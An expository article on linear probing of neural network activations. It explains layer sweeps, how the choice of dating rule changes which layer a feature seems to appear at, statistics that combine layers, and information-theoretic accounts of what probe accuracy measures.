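# Linear probes across layers: measuring when neural networks encode visual and linguistic features

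## Layers, features and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input, such as the part of speech of a word or the kind of object in a photograph. The network stays fixed while the probe trains. If the probe also predicts the property on new examples, the internal activity contains information about that property in a form that a simple rule can extract. Researchers usually train one probe for each layer, or stage of the network's computation, and compare the scores, which is called a layer sweep. Some repeat the sweep on copies of the network saved during training. Researchers have studied image classifiers, language models and models that combine the two in this way.

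### From input to activations

A neural network transforms its input in successive steps called layers. For a given input, each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation, which many papers call the representation. Numbering starts at the input, so layer 0 of a language model is the input embedding, before any processing.

In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, each layer slides small filters across the picture. Every filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map, and together these maps form an activation with a height, a width and one channel per filter. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list these sizes for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The last block they probed outputs a 7 by 7 grid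 with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers. To keep their probes manageable, they pooled each channel over the grid, leaving 2,048 numbers. For another network, Inception v3, where some early layers output a few million numbers, they drew 1,000 at random for each probe. The vector a probe receives is therefore often a summary of the activation, and pooling over the grid discards much of the information about where things were in the picture.

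Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep one vector for each token, which can be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network looks up a learned vector for each token, and the layers then revise these vectors using the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" appears earlier in the sentence. Vision transformers do the same with square image patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 vectors. A vision-language model (VLM) passes the output of an image encoder into a language model. Because each layer of these models holds many vectors, a study must state which token or patch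 it probed, or how it combined several, as well as the layer.

Most transformers share a further property that affects how a layer sweep looks. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from layer k−1 to layer k, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

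Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions in the text. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and h′ₖ is the vector after attention's output has been added. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the activation at any layer equals the input embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in this way. ResNet-50 has the same additive form.

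A property that layer 3 writes into the sum can therefore still be there at layer 30, even if no layer in between did anything with it. However, *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that each component receives only the current total, not the separate contributions, so whatever layer 3 added has to survive every later addition. Its proposed design keeps the outputs of all earlier components separate and feeds each new component a learned mixture of them. In such a network, "the activation at layer 30" could mean the mixture going in or the output coming out, and a probe might score differently on the two.

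### The probe

In probing research, a feature is a property of the input that someone can label, such as the orientation of an edge, the category of an object or the tense of a verb. Elsewhere in interpretability research, the word often means a structure inside the activations. The choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels instead marked a disc as "mine" or "yours", probes on the same network and board positions reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

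The probe itself is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, a vector of d numbers. W is a matrix with one row of d weights for each possible label, and b holds one offset per label. Multiplying and adding gives a score for each label. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one and can serve as probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct label. For a numerical feature such as a city's latitude, researchers drop the softmax and fit an ordinary linear regression.

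This training problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio gave this as one reason for preferring linear probes to deeper ones, since a poor score at some layer cannot be due to an unlucky starting point. A linear probe can still have many weights, though. One that maps 2,048 pooled channels to the 1,000 ImageNet categories has more than two million, enough to raise the question of how much the probe learns by itself.

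The network has to be frozen because training normally sends corrections from the output back through every layer. If the probe's errors changed the network, its layers would adapt to suit the probe, and the score would measure what the network can learn from the new labels. Alain and Bengio blocked these corrections, so probing left the network unchanged. Freezing also makes layers comparable. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, probes predict which token the network received at a given position, and they do best in the earliest layers. Since the network never adapted to this task, the differences between layers come from the activations. Freezing also saves computation, because the activations need computing only once. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second with ResNet-50, but could train on about 6,000 per second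 from stored activations.

### Linear separability

Two classes are linearly separable if a straight boundary can divide them: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. Suppose a layer had only two units, with these activations for six verbs:

| Verb | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 − unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walked | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| sang | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| took | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| walks | 2 | 1 | −1 |
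| sings | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| takes | 4 | 3 | −1 |

A cut-off on either unit alone sorts at most four of the six verbs correctly. The difference between the units sorts all six, because the line where the two units are equal separates the past forms from the present forms. A probe could use unit 2 as its score for "past" and unit 1 as its score for "present". For "walked", these scores are 2 and 1, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

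In other arrangements, no line separates the classes. For example, one class might consist of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two numbers together determine the class, but no linear probe can classify more than three of the four points correctly. If the next layer adds a third unit that holds the product of the first two, the classes become linearly separable, because unit 1 + unit 2 − 2 × product is 0 for one class and 1 for the other. The new layer puts existing information into a form that a linear probe can use, without adding any information about the input. Rising probe accuracy across layers often reflects this kind of change.

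In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a hyperplane can split 2,049 points in general position into any two groups, even groups assigned by coin flips. Perfect accuracy on the training examples therefore may not show that a layer encodes the feature, so researchers score probes on examples held back from training.

### Two meanings of "when"

A claim that a network encodes tense "early" can mean that probes for tense succeed at a low-numbered layer, near the input, or that they succeed on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from soon after training began. The two are independent, since a feature could become decodable within the first hours of training but only in the last layers. Measuring both gives a grid of scores, with layers along one side and checkpoints along the other. Alain and Bengio produced a small grid of this kind by probing Inception v3 at four moments over two weeks of training.

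Layer depth gives the order of computation but not its timing. Layer 5 runs after layer 4 because it needs layer 4's output, and the time between them depends on the hardware. Brain recordings, unlike layer sweeps, have a time axis. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, classifiers used magnetic recordings of the brain to tell which picture a person was looking at. They could do this from about 80 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, with a peak near 100. When a language model writes text, it goes through all its layers for each token, so layer 30 for one token runs before layer 2 for the next.

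### Present, decodable, used

The word "encodes" covers three different claims. The weakest is that the feature is present in the activations, so that some rule, however complicated, could recover it. This is often trivially true, just as the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a lion. Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the mistake of inferring too much from this. As Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing artificial neural networks*, objects may be decodable from the retina, but that does not mean that the retina recognises them.

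Linear decodability is a narrower property than presence. Lee and colleagues define it for one model, one location in that model, one feature and one distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly decodable if there are some W and b for which the expected error stays within a stated tolerance. Changing the model, location, feature or distribution can change the result. Every linearly decodable feature is present, but the four points above show that the converse is false, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the feature is missing.

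The usual argument for linear probes is that a linear readout resembles what the next stage of processing can do. Transformers give this argument some support, because attention modules and MLPs both begin by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix. But nonlinear steps follow, and Ivanova and colleagues object that a linear probe is therefore not a faithful model of the next layer, which may well extract information that the probe misses. Linear decodability is better treated as a convenient standard for how accessible information is than as the limit of what the network can use.

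The strongest claim is that the network uses the feature, so that changing it in the activations would change the output accordingly. A probe score cannot establish this because, as Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*, the experiment no longer involves the network's own task once the activations have been computed. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes recovered three properties of a bracket sequence from small transformers trained on such sequences, but interventions showed that the networks relied on only one.

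A good probe score also doesn't show that a feature makes up much of the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicted activations from features as well as features from activations. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, probes could still detect phonetic features, but these features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the activations.

### Where the method came from

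The idea comes from neuroscience. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and early studies averaged the signal over a whole region. Pattern decoding instead treats each voxel as a dimension and trains a classifier on the pattern across voxels. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes an early success from 2001, when Haxby and colleagues left out the area supposedly specialised for faces and could still detect from nearby tissue that a person was seeing a face. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of a pattern from the primary visual cortex. A voxel there contains about 40,000 neurons with mixed preferences, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, and each voxel responds only slightly more to one orientation than to others. A linear classifier could combine these small differences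 across voxels to identify the orientation.

The first warnings about decoding also came from neuroscience. Ritchie and colleagues reject the "decoder's dictum", their name for the inference that if information can be decoded from a brain area, that area represents it. Their strongest example is that classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, although most cells in MT encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Comparing probe scores across a network's layers can similarly mislead about which layer specialises in a feature.

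Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" to image networks in 2016, comparing probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once. They acknowledge that Montavon and colleagues had made a similar layer-by-layer comparison in 2011, with a nonlinear transformation before the linear classifier. Language researchers developed probing independently. Belinkov traces their work to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, followed by studies of translation systems and sentence vectors.

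Some of that work started from hypotheses. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) studied networks that evaluate arithmetic expressions, including one that reads them symbol by symbol. They listed strategies this network might follow, worked out what its internal state should then contain at each step, and trained "diagnostic classifiers" to check. For example, a network that adds as it goes should hold a running total. This use of probes is more demanding than searching for whatever is decodable, because a hypothesized strategy can turn out to be wrong.

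### The questions for the evidence

Suppose a layer sweep for tense gives poor scores up to layer 4 and good ones from layer 5. To conclude that the network encodes tense at layer 5, researchers need a rule for choosing one layer from the scores, and some idea of whether another reasonable rule would choose a different one. They also need to know whether the probe would have done as well on a network with random weights or on random labels, whether it detects tense or only the word endings that usually go with it, and whether removing tense from the activations at layer 5 would change the network's output. The same questions apply to checkpoints, where researchers also need to know whether the point in training when a probe first succeeds is related to the point when the network starts to get tense right.

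## How a set of probe scores becomes a claim about when a feature appears

A layer sweep produces one score per layer. Researchers then use a dating rule to pick the layer at which the feature seems to appear. Changing the rule or the way the scores are obtained can shift the result by several layers, even when the network is the same.

### The sweep, step by step

The labelling scheme alone can change which layers a probe relies on. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, in a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer language model. For the same English sentences, the PropBank labelling scheme had 5 roles, VerbNet 23 and FrameNet 189. The probes read the vectors of a verb and one participant, and could draw on any layer for each. For the verb, the PropBank probe relied on the same layers as a probe for grammatical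 relations. The VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers, which carry information about the word itself. This is probably because both schemes assign roles according to groups of similar verbs. For the participant, the scheme made little difference.

The next step is to run every example through the frozen network and store the activations. The same layer number can refer to different layers in two papers, because some studies count the input embedding as layer 0 and others, such as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, leave it out of their numbering.

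Researchers must also choose which token to read. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for the letters of a word. They first read the word's own tokens in a sentence that had nothing to do with spelling. Accuracy for the last letter was higher than a baseline that used only simple properties of the word, such as its length, and 73% of that advantage was present at layer 0. They then read the final token of a prompt such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". Accuracy at that token rose briefly at about 10% of the network's depth and again past the halfway point, where larger models gained much more than small ones. The same feature in the same network can therefore seem to appear very early or rather late, depending on which token is read.

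Averaging over tokens can also change the scores and which layer is best. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations from the activations of language models reading answers. It scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, averaging over the whole answer gave 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the second-to-last token. With averaging, the best layer was just past the midpoint in models with 28 to 48 layers, whereas earlier work with single tokens had found late layers best. Another option is to take the best position at each layer, as *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does for diagrams in vision-language models. Taking the best of many noisy scores biases the result upward, which makes it easier to pass the chance-level threshold that study uses.

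Activations also differ in scale between layers. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that they grew about eightfold from the early to the late layers of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model. When he added noise of a fixed size to the activations, probes on late layers seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as probes on early ones. Correcting for scale reduced the ratio to about two. Scale can also make the ordinary scores of early layers worse than they should be, because researchers usually penalise large probe weights, and a layer with small activations needs larger weights to make the same predictions. The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for information about later events in a story, computes both numbers from the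 training examples and reuses them on the test examples, so that nothing about the test set leaks into the fit.

Some studies then reduce the number of dimensions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, used principal component analysis to reduce the activations at three token positions from 10,752 numbers per layer to 128. This method keeps the directions along which the data vary most, but at layer 22 the 128 components kept only 52.7% of the variance. Because the method ignores the labels, it can discard a feature that lies along a direction with little variance. If that happens at some layers and not others, the feature will seem to appear or disappear between them.

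To fit the probe, researchers minimise

cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small λ lets the probe memorise its training examples, while a large one can prevent it from using a feature that is there. The best value can differ between layers. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* therefore tries five values, from 0.01 to 100, for each probe separately. Acharya and colleagues instead standardise the activations and use the same penalty throughout.

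The type of classifier can matter even more. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid one of eight numbers in a text of 16,000 tokens, ended the text with a question about it, and trained classifiers to identify the number from the activation at the last token. In an ordinary 18-layer transformer, logistic regression, the standard linear probe, reached its highest accuracy, 95%, at layer 10. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, never exceeded 31% and did best at layer 0, which in this paper is the output of the first processing layer, not the embedding. A researcher who had used only random forests and looked for the peak would have placed the feature at layer 0 instead of layer 10.

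How researchers split the data into training and test examples can also make a feature seem to appear in an earlier layer than it does. If "walked" occurs in both sets, a probe for tense can memorise that this word is a past form. This is easiest in early layers, where the word's identity is clearest. Acharya and colleagues kept all examples of a word on the same side of the split.

The choice of score also matters when several layers do well. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. Accuracy was nearly the same at layer 1 (97.5%) and layer 2 (97.3%), but description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, was about a fifth higher at layer 2 (103,000 versus 85,000).

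Finally, researchers can repeat the sweep with other random seeds. Because the fitting is convex, scores should vary mainly with the choice of training examples, but that variation can be enough to change which layer scores best. Niu, Lu and Penn point out in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points in one set of BERT scores for tense. Small datasets make the problem worse. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) had only 60 questionnaire items about personality, so each item accounted for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

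### Rules for choosing one layer

The simplest rule dates a feature to the first layer where the probe's score passes a threshold. The choice of threshold varies widely. Reblitz-Richardson used 60% for a choice between two labels, where guessing gives 50%, while *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which probes for digits and carries in arithmetic, required accuracy at or near 100%. A low threshold finds the layer where a feature can first be detected, and a high one finds the layer where the probe can read it reliably. The same threshold also shouldn't be used for features with different numbers of labels, because 60% accuracy is close to chance with two labels but far above it with 50.

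Scores do not always rise steadily across layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) measures scores relative to layer 0 in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The reasoning score drops below zero between layers 6 and 14 and recovers at layer 15. It could therefore first exceed zero before the dip, but it only stays above zero from layer 15 onward. A threshold rule needs to specify whether a feature appears when the score first crosses the threshold or when it crosses for good.

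Another rule sets the threshold relative to the best layer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) takes the earliest layer ℓ for which

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

The study introduced this rule to choose a layer whose probes would work in new contexts, but other researchers can also use it to identify the layer where a feature appears. Because the rule subtracts 0.5, the 95% applies to the improvement over chance. When the score is accuracy, the chance rate is subtracted instead of 0.5. Some researchers skip the subtraction and use 95% of the raw peak, which is easier to reach.

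The peak rule takes the layer with the highest score. It needs no threshold, but it is unstable when many layers score almost equally well. Reblitz-Richardson found that the peak moved between seeds once many layers were close to 100%, and so reported it only as "mid-network". Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the best layer is, and tends to do so more in deeper networks, which have more layers to pick from. To address this, Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and used separate data to choose the best layer and to score it. The exaggeration in their case was small, at most 0.019.

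The last common rule picks the layer with the largest gain over the one before it. The gain helps locate the layer that changed something, whereas a high score at layer 12 may only mean that the activation still contains what layer 9 added. Qiao and colleagues plotted these gains in accuracy for seven networks as a heat map. Six of the networks alternated layers in which each token could draw on all earlier text with layers in which it could draw only on a window of recent tokens or a compressed summary of the past. The gains in the middle of these networks occurred almost entirely at the layers with full access, and the layers between them often lowered accuracy.

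The map suggests that the layers with full access retrieve the hidden number, and a separate experiment supports this. Restricting those layers to about 2,000 tokens made the networks much worse at predicting words that depended on distant text, while restricting the other layers made little difference.

Applied to the published accuracies, the four rules agree completely for one network and differ by up to four layers for the others shown here:

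| Network | First layer at 50% or more | Largest gain | Within 5% of peak, above chance | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access in every layer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alternating, window of 128 tokens | 9 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Alternating, window of 512 tokens | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Alternating, summary (Mamba-2) | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 |

In the ordinary transformer, accuracy jumps from 48% to 95% in one layer, so the rule for deciding when the feature appears hardly matters. In the network with a window of 128 tokens, accuracy jumps to 77% at layer 9, falls back, and doesn't reach 85% until layer 13.

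### Statistics that combine layers

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued that probing one layer at a time can mislead, because information may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. They proposed statistics that combine layers and used them to argue that BERT processes grammar before meaning, a conclusion that Niu and colleagues dispute.

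For the first statistic, a single probe reads a weighted sum of all layers,

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, L is the last layer and γ is an overall scale. The mixing weights s₀ to s_L are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts them together with the probe, so layers that help with the task should receive more weight. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

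centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ, summed from ℓ = 0 to L

However, a weight also depends on the size of the activations it multiplies. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, 2021) examined XLNet, a language model whose embedding layer has far smaller activations than its other layers. An earlier study had found a large weight on that layer and concluded that the embedding was important. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weight only compensated for the small activations.

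They suggest computing the centre of gravity from separate probes instead. Each layer's score is its compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. The centre of gravity is then Σ ℓc_ℓ / Σ c_ℓ, where c_ℓ is the compression at layer ℓ. This avoids the learned weights, but a layer that gives no help still has a compression of 1, so it counts in the average. If a feature is hard to decode everywhere, all layers have similar scores and the result is close to the middle of the network, regardless of which layer makes the feature easiest to read.

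Tenney and colleagues' second statistic uses a series of cumulative probes. The probe for layer ℓ reads a weighted sum of layers 0 to ℓ, so each probe has access to one more layer than the last. If C_ℓ is its score, the gain from adding layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = C_ℓ − C_ℓ₋₁

Their third statistic, the expected layer, averages the layer numbers using these gains as weights:

expected layer = Σ ℓΔ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, both summed from ℓ = 1 to L

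The expected layer is roughly the average layer at which the probe first gets an example right, counting only examples that it gets wrong at layer 0 and right at a later layer. This restriction can exclude most of the data. In Tenney and colleagues' work, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, so the expected layer describes only some of the remaining 11%. The gain from adding a layer can also be negative, because the extra layer can cause the probe to overfit. A negative gain acts as a negative weight, so the result is no longer an average in the usual sense.

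### A worked example

The following scores are invented. They could come from probes for tense in a small network with an embedding and five further layers.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Cumulative score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gain in cumulative score | – | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

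A threshold of 0.80 on the single-layer scores gives layer 2. The largest gain, 0.13, also gives layer 2. The peak is 0.91, and 95% of that is 0.8645, which layer 2 just misses, so this rule gives layer 3. The peak itself is at layer 4. The expected layer is

(1 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.13 + 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.00) / 0.31 = 0.57 / 0.31 ≈ 1.8

The centre of gravity requires mixing weights, which come from training and cannot be worked out from the scores. If the weights for layers 0 to 5 were 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15, the centre of gravity would be 3.1.

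Tense therefore appears at layer 1.8, 2, 3, 3.1 or 4 of the same network, depending on the measure, and all five values are calculated correctly. The expected layer is low because most of the improvement comes early, and the peak is late because scores keep rising slowly after that. A threshold of 0.60 would give layer 0.

At layer 5, the single-layer probe's score drops to 0.86 because tense has become harder to read there, while the cumulative probe's score stays at 0.91 because it can still use layer 4. A single-layer curve can therefore drop even when an earlier layer held the information in an accessible form.

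### Can layer numbers be averaged?

Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer because layer numbers are ordinal data, which give the order of the layers but not the distances between them. The expected layer is an average, so it treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 11 to layer 12, although one step may change the activations far more than the other.

This can change which of two features seems to come first. Suppose feature A makes half of its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 4, and feature B makes all of its gain at layer 3. The expected layers are 2.5 for A and 3 for B, so A looks earlier. Now suppose layer 4 does much more computation than the others, so a researcher places the four layers at positions 1, 2, 3 and 8. The layers are in the same order, but the expected positions are 4.5 for A and 3 for B, so B looks earlier. Threshold and peak rules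 do not have this problem, because they use only the order of the layers.

The average is defensible if depth means the number of layers the network has run, but even then it doesn't show how spread out the gains are. A feature that improves a little at every layer gets an expected layer near the middle, just like one that appears suddenly halfway through. Niu and colleagues argue that this makes the statistic uninterpretable for BERT's most semantic tasks, where the gains are spread over nearly the whole network.

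Their alternative is to rank the layers by gain, with 1 for the largest, and compare the ranks with the order of the layers using Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of layers in which the deeper layer has the smaller gain minus the number in which it has the larger gain, all divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the gain always shrinks with depth and −1 if it always grows. In the invented example, the gains at layers 1 to 5 have ranks 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The deeper layer has the smaller gain in nine of the ten pairs, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which means that the larger gains mostly come early.

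Ranks avoid any assumption about distances, but they discard the size of the gains. The difference between 0.13 and 0.05 counts as much as the one between 0.01 and 0.00, which could easily be noise. In a network with many layers, most of the pairs may involve gains this small.

### Comparing networks of different depths

Layer 10 is near the end of a 12-layer network but in the first quarter of one with 48 layers. Researchers therefore often compare networks by relative depth, ℓ/L, which runs from 0 at the embedding to 1 at the last layer. Harada and Hamada used this scale for their personality probes and found that accuracy levelled off at about 0.2 in all the models they tested. Smaller and larger versions of the same model had similar accuracy curves.

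Some evidence suggests that deeper networks spread similar processing over more layers. Tenney and colleagues noticed a "stretching effect" between BERT models with 12 and 24 layers, in which the layers that mattered for a task were at roughly the same relative depth in both. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested the idea by predicting the activations of a deeper Qwen 2.5 model from those of a shallower one. The results suggested that the deeper model was mostly a stretched-out version of the shallower one.

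Stretching may not hold for every feature. In Acharya and colleagues' study, the early rise in letter information came at about the same relative depth in models of all sizes. In later layers, information about a word's most frequent letter became more accessible at the answer token than at the word itself. With three solved examples in the prompt, this change happened at a median relative depth of 0.77 in the eight smaller models and 0.59 in the eight larger ones. Acharya and colleagues call this result exploratory because the other comparisons were not statistically significant and probing 12 layers locates a change only to within about 0.08 in relative depth.

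Relative depth also doesn't show the amount of processing. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 24 of 48 are both at 0.5, but the second comes after four times as many steps. In vision-language models, the scale can start partway through the computation. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* plots its language-model results from 0 at the language model's input to 1 at its last layer, so the image has already passed through a whole image encoder before depth 0.

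## What probe accuracy can measure, according to information theory

A network cannot add information about its input, because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output. Whether a photograph shows a lion, for example, is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. Yet linear probes often do better in deeper layers, which is the puzzle Alain and Bengio began with. Even layers with random weights can help a probe. In a small untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2%, although the random weights contained no information about digits.

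### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a label T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for eight equally likely labels. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows the activation R. The mutual information between label and activation is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

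According to the data processing inequality, computation cannot increase this quantity. For two successive layers,

I(T; Rₖ₊₁) ≤ I(T; Rₖ)

This is because any method for predicting the label from layer k+1 can also be used from layer k, by first computing layer k+1.

The data processing inequality applies to a layer's whole output, not to each token's vector. At layer 0, the vector for "love" contains at most the word and its position. A probe cannot tell whether the word is the subject, as in "love is blind", or the object, as in "greed can blind love". Attention then brings in information from the other words. A probe that reads one token can therefore detect a real increase in information, even though the layer as a whole has gained none.

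### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the natural aim of probing is to estimate I(T; R). A probe's cross-entropy, measured in bits and written H_q(T | R), splits into two parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the labels and the probe's. It is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other, so

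I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In the English data, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe's cross-entropy on BERT's vectors was 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore held at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech.

Every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate, however complex it is. This contradicts the usual preference for simple probes. Many researchers worry that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Pimentel and colleagues replied that learning the task and revealing what the network encodes are no different in terms of mutual information.

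Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by rearranging the same equation:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

Cross-entropy can be low because the activation holds a lot of information about the feature or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely. The difference matters most when researchers compare layers.

Suppose a network never gives two different sentences the same vectors. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the vectors. Neither computing the vectors from the sentence nor recovering the sentence from the vectors can add information about the label, so both must contain exactly the same amount. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for syntax in BERT's vectors makes little sense under this definition, because the answer is known in advance. If every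 layer preserves the sentence, H(T) and I(T; R) are the same at every layer, and any difference in cross-entropy between layers comes from the KL term. The curve then shows only how well the probe can approximate the true relation between the vectors and the label at each layer.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's vectors are unique because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding result for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models, in which each token draws only on earlier text. The distance between two prompts' last-token vectors is a smooth function of the network's weights, and a function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only for a vanishingly small set of weight choices. They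 rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors, then show that training from random weights has zero probability of producing weights in the exceptional set.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same last-token vector at any layer. An algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Measured by mutual information, every feature of the preceding text is therefore available from the first layer onward, so a layer sweep cannot show where a feature first appears. The proof does not cover vision transformers, which they leave as an open problem.

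### The test on eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much more information multilingual BERT provides than a simple control. They probed BERT with deep non-linear networks, training 50 for each estimate and keeping the best. The control was fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The difference in information, which they call the gain, measures how much the context in BERT's vectors helps.

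For part of speech, BERT beat the control in only five of the eleven languages, by 8.8% of the label's entropy in Korean, 4.4% in both English and Marathi, 2.8% in Urdu and 0.5% in Czech. For dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, BERT beat the control in every language, but by only 1.2% (Turkish) to 12.2% (English).

These percentages make BERT's contribution look smaller than it is, because the word alone removes most of the uncertainty. For English dependency labels, the control left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained after the control.

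The part-of-speech results also included negative gains, down to −4.2% in Turkish. These are impossible in theory, because BERT's vector determines the word and so must hold at least as much information as the control. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to limited training data. Even their powerful probes therefore partly measured how easy the information was to extract. They acknowledged that their theory did not define ease of extraction.

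### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a definition that takes the limits of the predictor into account. Choose a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the class can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = inf over q in V of E[−log₂ q(T | R)]

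H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore R. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, it is proportional to R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is roughly the entropy of the labels minus the probe's cross-entropy on new examples. An ordinary layer sweep provides the data needed to estimate this difference.

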